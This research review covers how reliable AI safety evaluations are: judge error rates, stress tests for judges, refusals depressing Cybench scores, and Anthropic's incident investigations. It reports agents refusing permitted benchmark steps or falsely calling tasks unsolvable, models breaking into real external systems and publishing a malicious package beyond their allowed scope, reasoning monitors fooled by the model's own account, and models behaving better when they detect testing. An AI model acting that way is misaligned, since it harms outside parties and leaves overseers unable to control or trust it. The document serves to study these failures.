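Some other judges make quite different errors. *SARSteer* (2025) introduces a method for getting audio-input models to refuse harmful requests. When people labelled 500 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, they found that it had flagged 43 harmless answers and missed only three harmful ones. In all 43, the model had refused and then added something harmless, such as an explanation of the danger or a legitimate alternative. This judge could therefore rate a model that explains its refusals as less safe than one that refuses in a single sentence.

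The judge used in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) wrongly flagged about 10 of roughly 75 harmless answers and missed 26 of about 195 harmful ones, an error rate of 13 percent in each group. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* reports a false-positive rate of 3.7 percent and concludes that the judge is rarely too strict, but that rate is a share of all 270 answers in the check, most of which were harmful.

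Using harmless and harmful cases as separate denominators makes the judges easier to compare:

| Judge | Harmless cases wrongly flagged | Harmful cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, in Hu and colleagues | 5% | 52% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, in Hu and colleagues | 2% | 68% |
| The judge in *SARSteer* | 14% | 2% |
| The judge in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 13% | 13% |

The answers and definitions of harm differ, so the table does not rank the judges. It does show that testers should measure both kinds of error before assuming that a model judge is cautious or lenient. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests models on human rights, three judges missed more violations than they wrongly flagged, by up to twenty to one, while another judge did the reverse. One judge's safety filter often blocked it from grading the bad answers. If testers leave such cases out, the model under test looks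 safer because its worst answers are missing from the results.

Keyword matching can also err in either direction. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a keyword check flagged fewer than 1 percent of answers as unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones. Wedd, by contrast, found that keyword graders had counted up to 84 times as many successful attacks as model graders. Wedd also argues that model graders misjudge even obvious cases, but the evidence is weak, since six of the seven graders tested made no mistakes on 20 clear examples.

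According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), model judges are better at spotting explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

### Stress tests for judges

*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes a tool for testing judges, built by Dev, Sloan and colleagues at the research organisation RAND. The tool takes an answer with a known verdict and makes altered copies. Some changes should reverse the verdict, such as rewriting a safe answer so that it clearly breaks the rules. Others should not affect it, such as adding blank lines, paraphrasing the answer, or making it longer without changing the content. Zhang and colleagues tested graders in a similar way, using near misses and harmless variations.

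The RAND team tested four judges on four benchmarks. Two of these contain harmful requests: HarmBench, which is general, and FORTRESS, which concerns national security and public safety. Averaged over all the tests, the judges gave the expected verdict 61 to 74 percent of the time on HarmBench and 63 to 79 percent on FORTRESS. The paper calls the judges robust on these two benchmarks, which seems fair only in comparison with a third, on grading student essays, where they scored 37 to 53 percent. When a rewrite should have reversed the verdict, the judges got it right 63 percent of the time on HarmBench and 50 percent on FORTRESS.

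Formatting changes often lowered the scores further, but they can't explain the whole problem, because the judges averaged only 68 percent on exact copies of the HarmBench answers. The samples were very small, with ten original answers from each of these benchmarks, so the results are better evidence that judges need testing than of how often they fail.

The fourth benchmark, AgentHarm, gives agents harmful tasks with several steps. Here the tool edited 16 transcripts so that they broke the rules and another 16 so that they complied. A person had to correct 14 of the 16 violations, mainly because the safety training of the model doing the editing got in the way. The judges then made these mistakes:

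| Judge | Violations missed, out of 16 | Compliant transcripts flagged, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 | 1 |

Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made six mistakes each, but one mostly gave false reassurance and the other mostly raised false alarms. Adding judges did not help on this small sample, where the best panel of three made as many mistakes as GPT-4o alone.

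The international exercise compared two model judges with people on a larger scale. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the human verdict on 15 to 36 percent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 percent. Seah and colleagues found that the judges were usually more lenient than people, though both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese. In one task, an agent had to move money from stolen accounts to a personal account, and the judges treated the request as harmless. In another, a judge noted that the agent had begun to carry out a harmful task but still labeled the response an outright refusal.

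Not all of these disagreements were the judges' mistakes, because the human annotators also differed on borderline cases, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Like the maintainers who disagree about null pointers, the annotators needed a rule for what counts as a violation before anyone could say which verdict was wrong.

### A low Cybench score that came from refusals

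Reading transcripts can show why a model failed a dangerous-capability test. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026), a guide by researchers from AISI, CAISI, METR and other organisations, gives an example. The researchers ran agents on Cybench's 40 hacking challenges ten times each, and the scores were unexpectedly low.

The low-scoring transcripts showed that the agents had sometimes declined an important step as "too dangerous" or given up halfway. The grader scored these runs correctly, since the agents had not found the answers, but it would have been a mistake to read the scores as a measure of ability. A model that refuses a request may accept the same request worded differently, so a low score caused by refusals gives false reassurance about what the model can do.

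To find out how common refusals were, the team first searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous". This missed many refusals, because models refuse in varied language. The team then had a language model sort the transcripts into four groups:

- The agent tried to solve the task.
- It refused at some point but still made real progress.
- It avoided the task without openly refusing.
- It refused throughout and never tried.

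The model chose the right group for 99 percent of 400 transcripts labelled by one researcher. This is a very good result, but it depends on the labels and categories being right.

While checking the results, the team noticed that some agents had abandoned a task, claiming that it was unsolvable or that the test environment was broken. They widened the third group to include these agents. Such claims are sometimes correct, so the wider group could hide a fault in the harness. AISI once made a task impossible by accident, and an agent that correctly reported this and stopped would count as having refused.

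The guide's advice to deal with problems in the environment first would prevent this mistake. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), a language model rates each transcript from 0 to 3 for missing tools and services, where 3 means the problem made the agent fail. Evaluators could set those transcripts aside before counting refusals.

One objection is that a model reading many transcripts has the same weaknesses as any other model judge. Kirgis and colleagues accept that log analysis is imperfect but argue that it still gives useful information at a reasonable cost. The Cybench example supports them, since even a few transcripts revealed something that the score could not.

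### When the harness and the model are both at fault

The four incidents in Anthropic's search show the opposite danger of blaming the harness for behavior that the model is partly responsible for. In each test, the model had to find hidden information by breaking into a fictional target. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described the first three incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had apparently mistaken real systems for part of the simulation, as the prompt had led them to expect.

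In September, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation because it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on a public software registry while repeatedly writing that everything was simulated. When Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from that run separately to fresh copies of the model, the copies classified 79 percent of it as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly identified only 1 percent as such.

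Anthropic then tested whether the mistaken belief explained the behaviour by restarting the model from chosen points in the transcript, changing what it had just seen, and recording what it did next. When Anthropic showed the model stronger evidence of a real network just before it committed to publishing the package, the share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent. But it still acted outside the test environment in about 45 percent of runs, the same as before. When a message stated outright that the system was live on the public internet, the model never continued by the original route, but in 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

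These results suggest that both the harness and the model were at fault. A plain correction of the false statement in the prompt mostly stopped the behaviour, but the model had also carried on despite evidence that should have made it stop and check. A crash in fuzzing can likewise come from the harness, the library or both, so finding a harness error does not prove that the library is sound.

The other incidents had different mixtures of causes:

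- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. The prompt had set no limits on where to look. A notice that access was forbidden reduced its actions against the company from about 69 to 23 percent of reruns, and a direct instruction stopped them.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abort the task. The abort command failed because of another harness fault. The model tried to give up seven more times, but in the end it broke into an outside system.
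- An internal research model stopped once it realised that its target was real. In July, Anthropic had treated this as a hopeful sign. When it restarted the model from the same point, the model stopped in only about 5.5 percent of runs, so the original reassurance had rested on a lucky outcome.

Anthropic was investigating its own models and used language models to grade many of the reruns. The reruns began partway through transcripts that often already contained harmful actions, which may have encouraged the models to take more. Anthropic has given METR access to the transcripts for an independent investigation.

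Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on that reasoning and wrongly classified the environment as simulated. A monitor that relies on a model's explanation can repeat the model's mistake.

In a separate incident, AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model again took unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). This makes it harder to blame all the unauthorised actions on the misconfiguration.

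Newer Claude models seem to behave better. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30 percent figure may not predict their behavior on a real network. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models noticing that they are being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

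A harness can accidentally reveal to a model that it is being tested. In AgentHarm, error messages showed the model a file path containing the word "benchmark", and evaluators noticed only later. If a model behaves well because it has seen such a clue, its good score is another kind of false reassurance.
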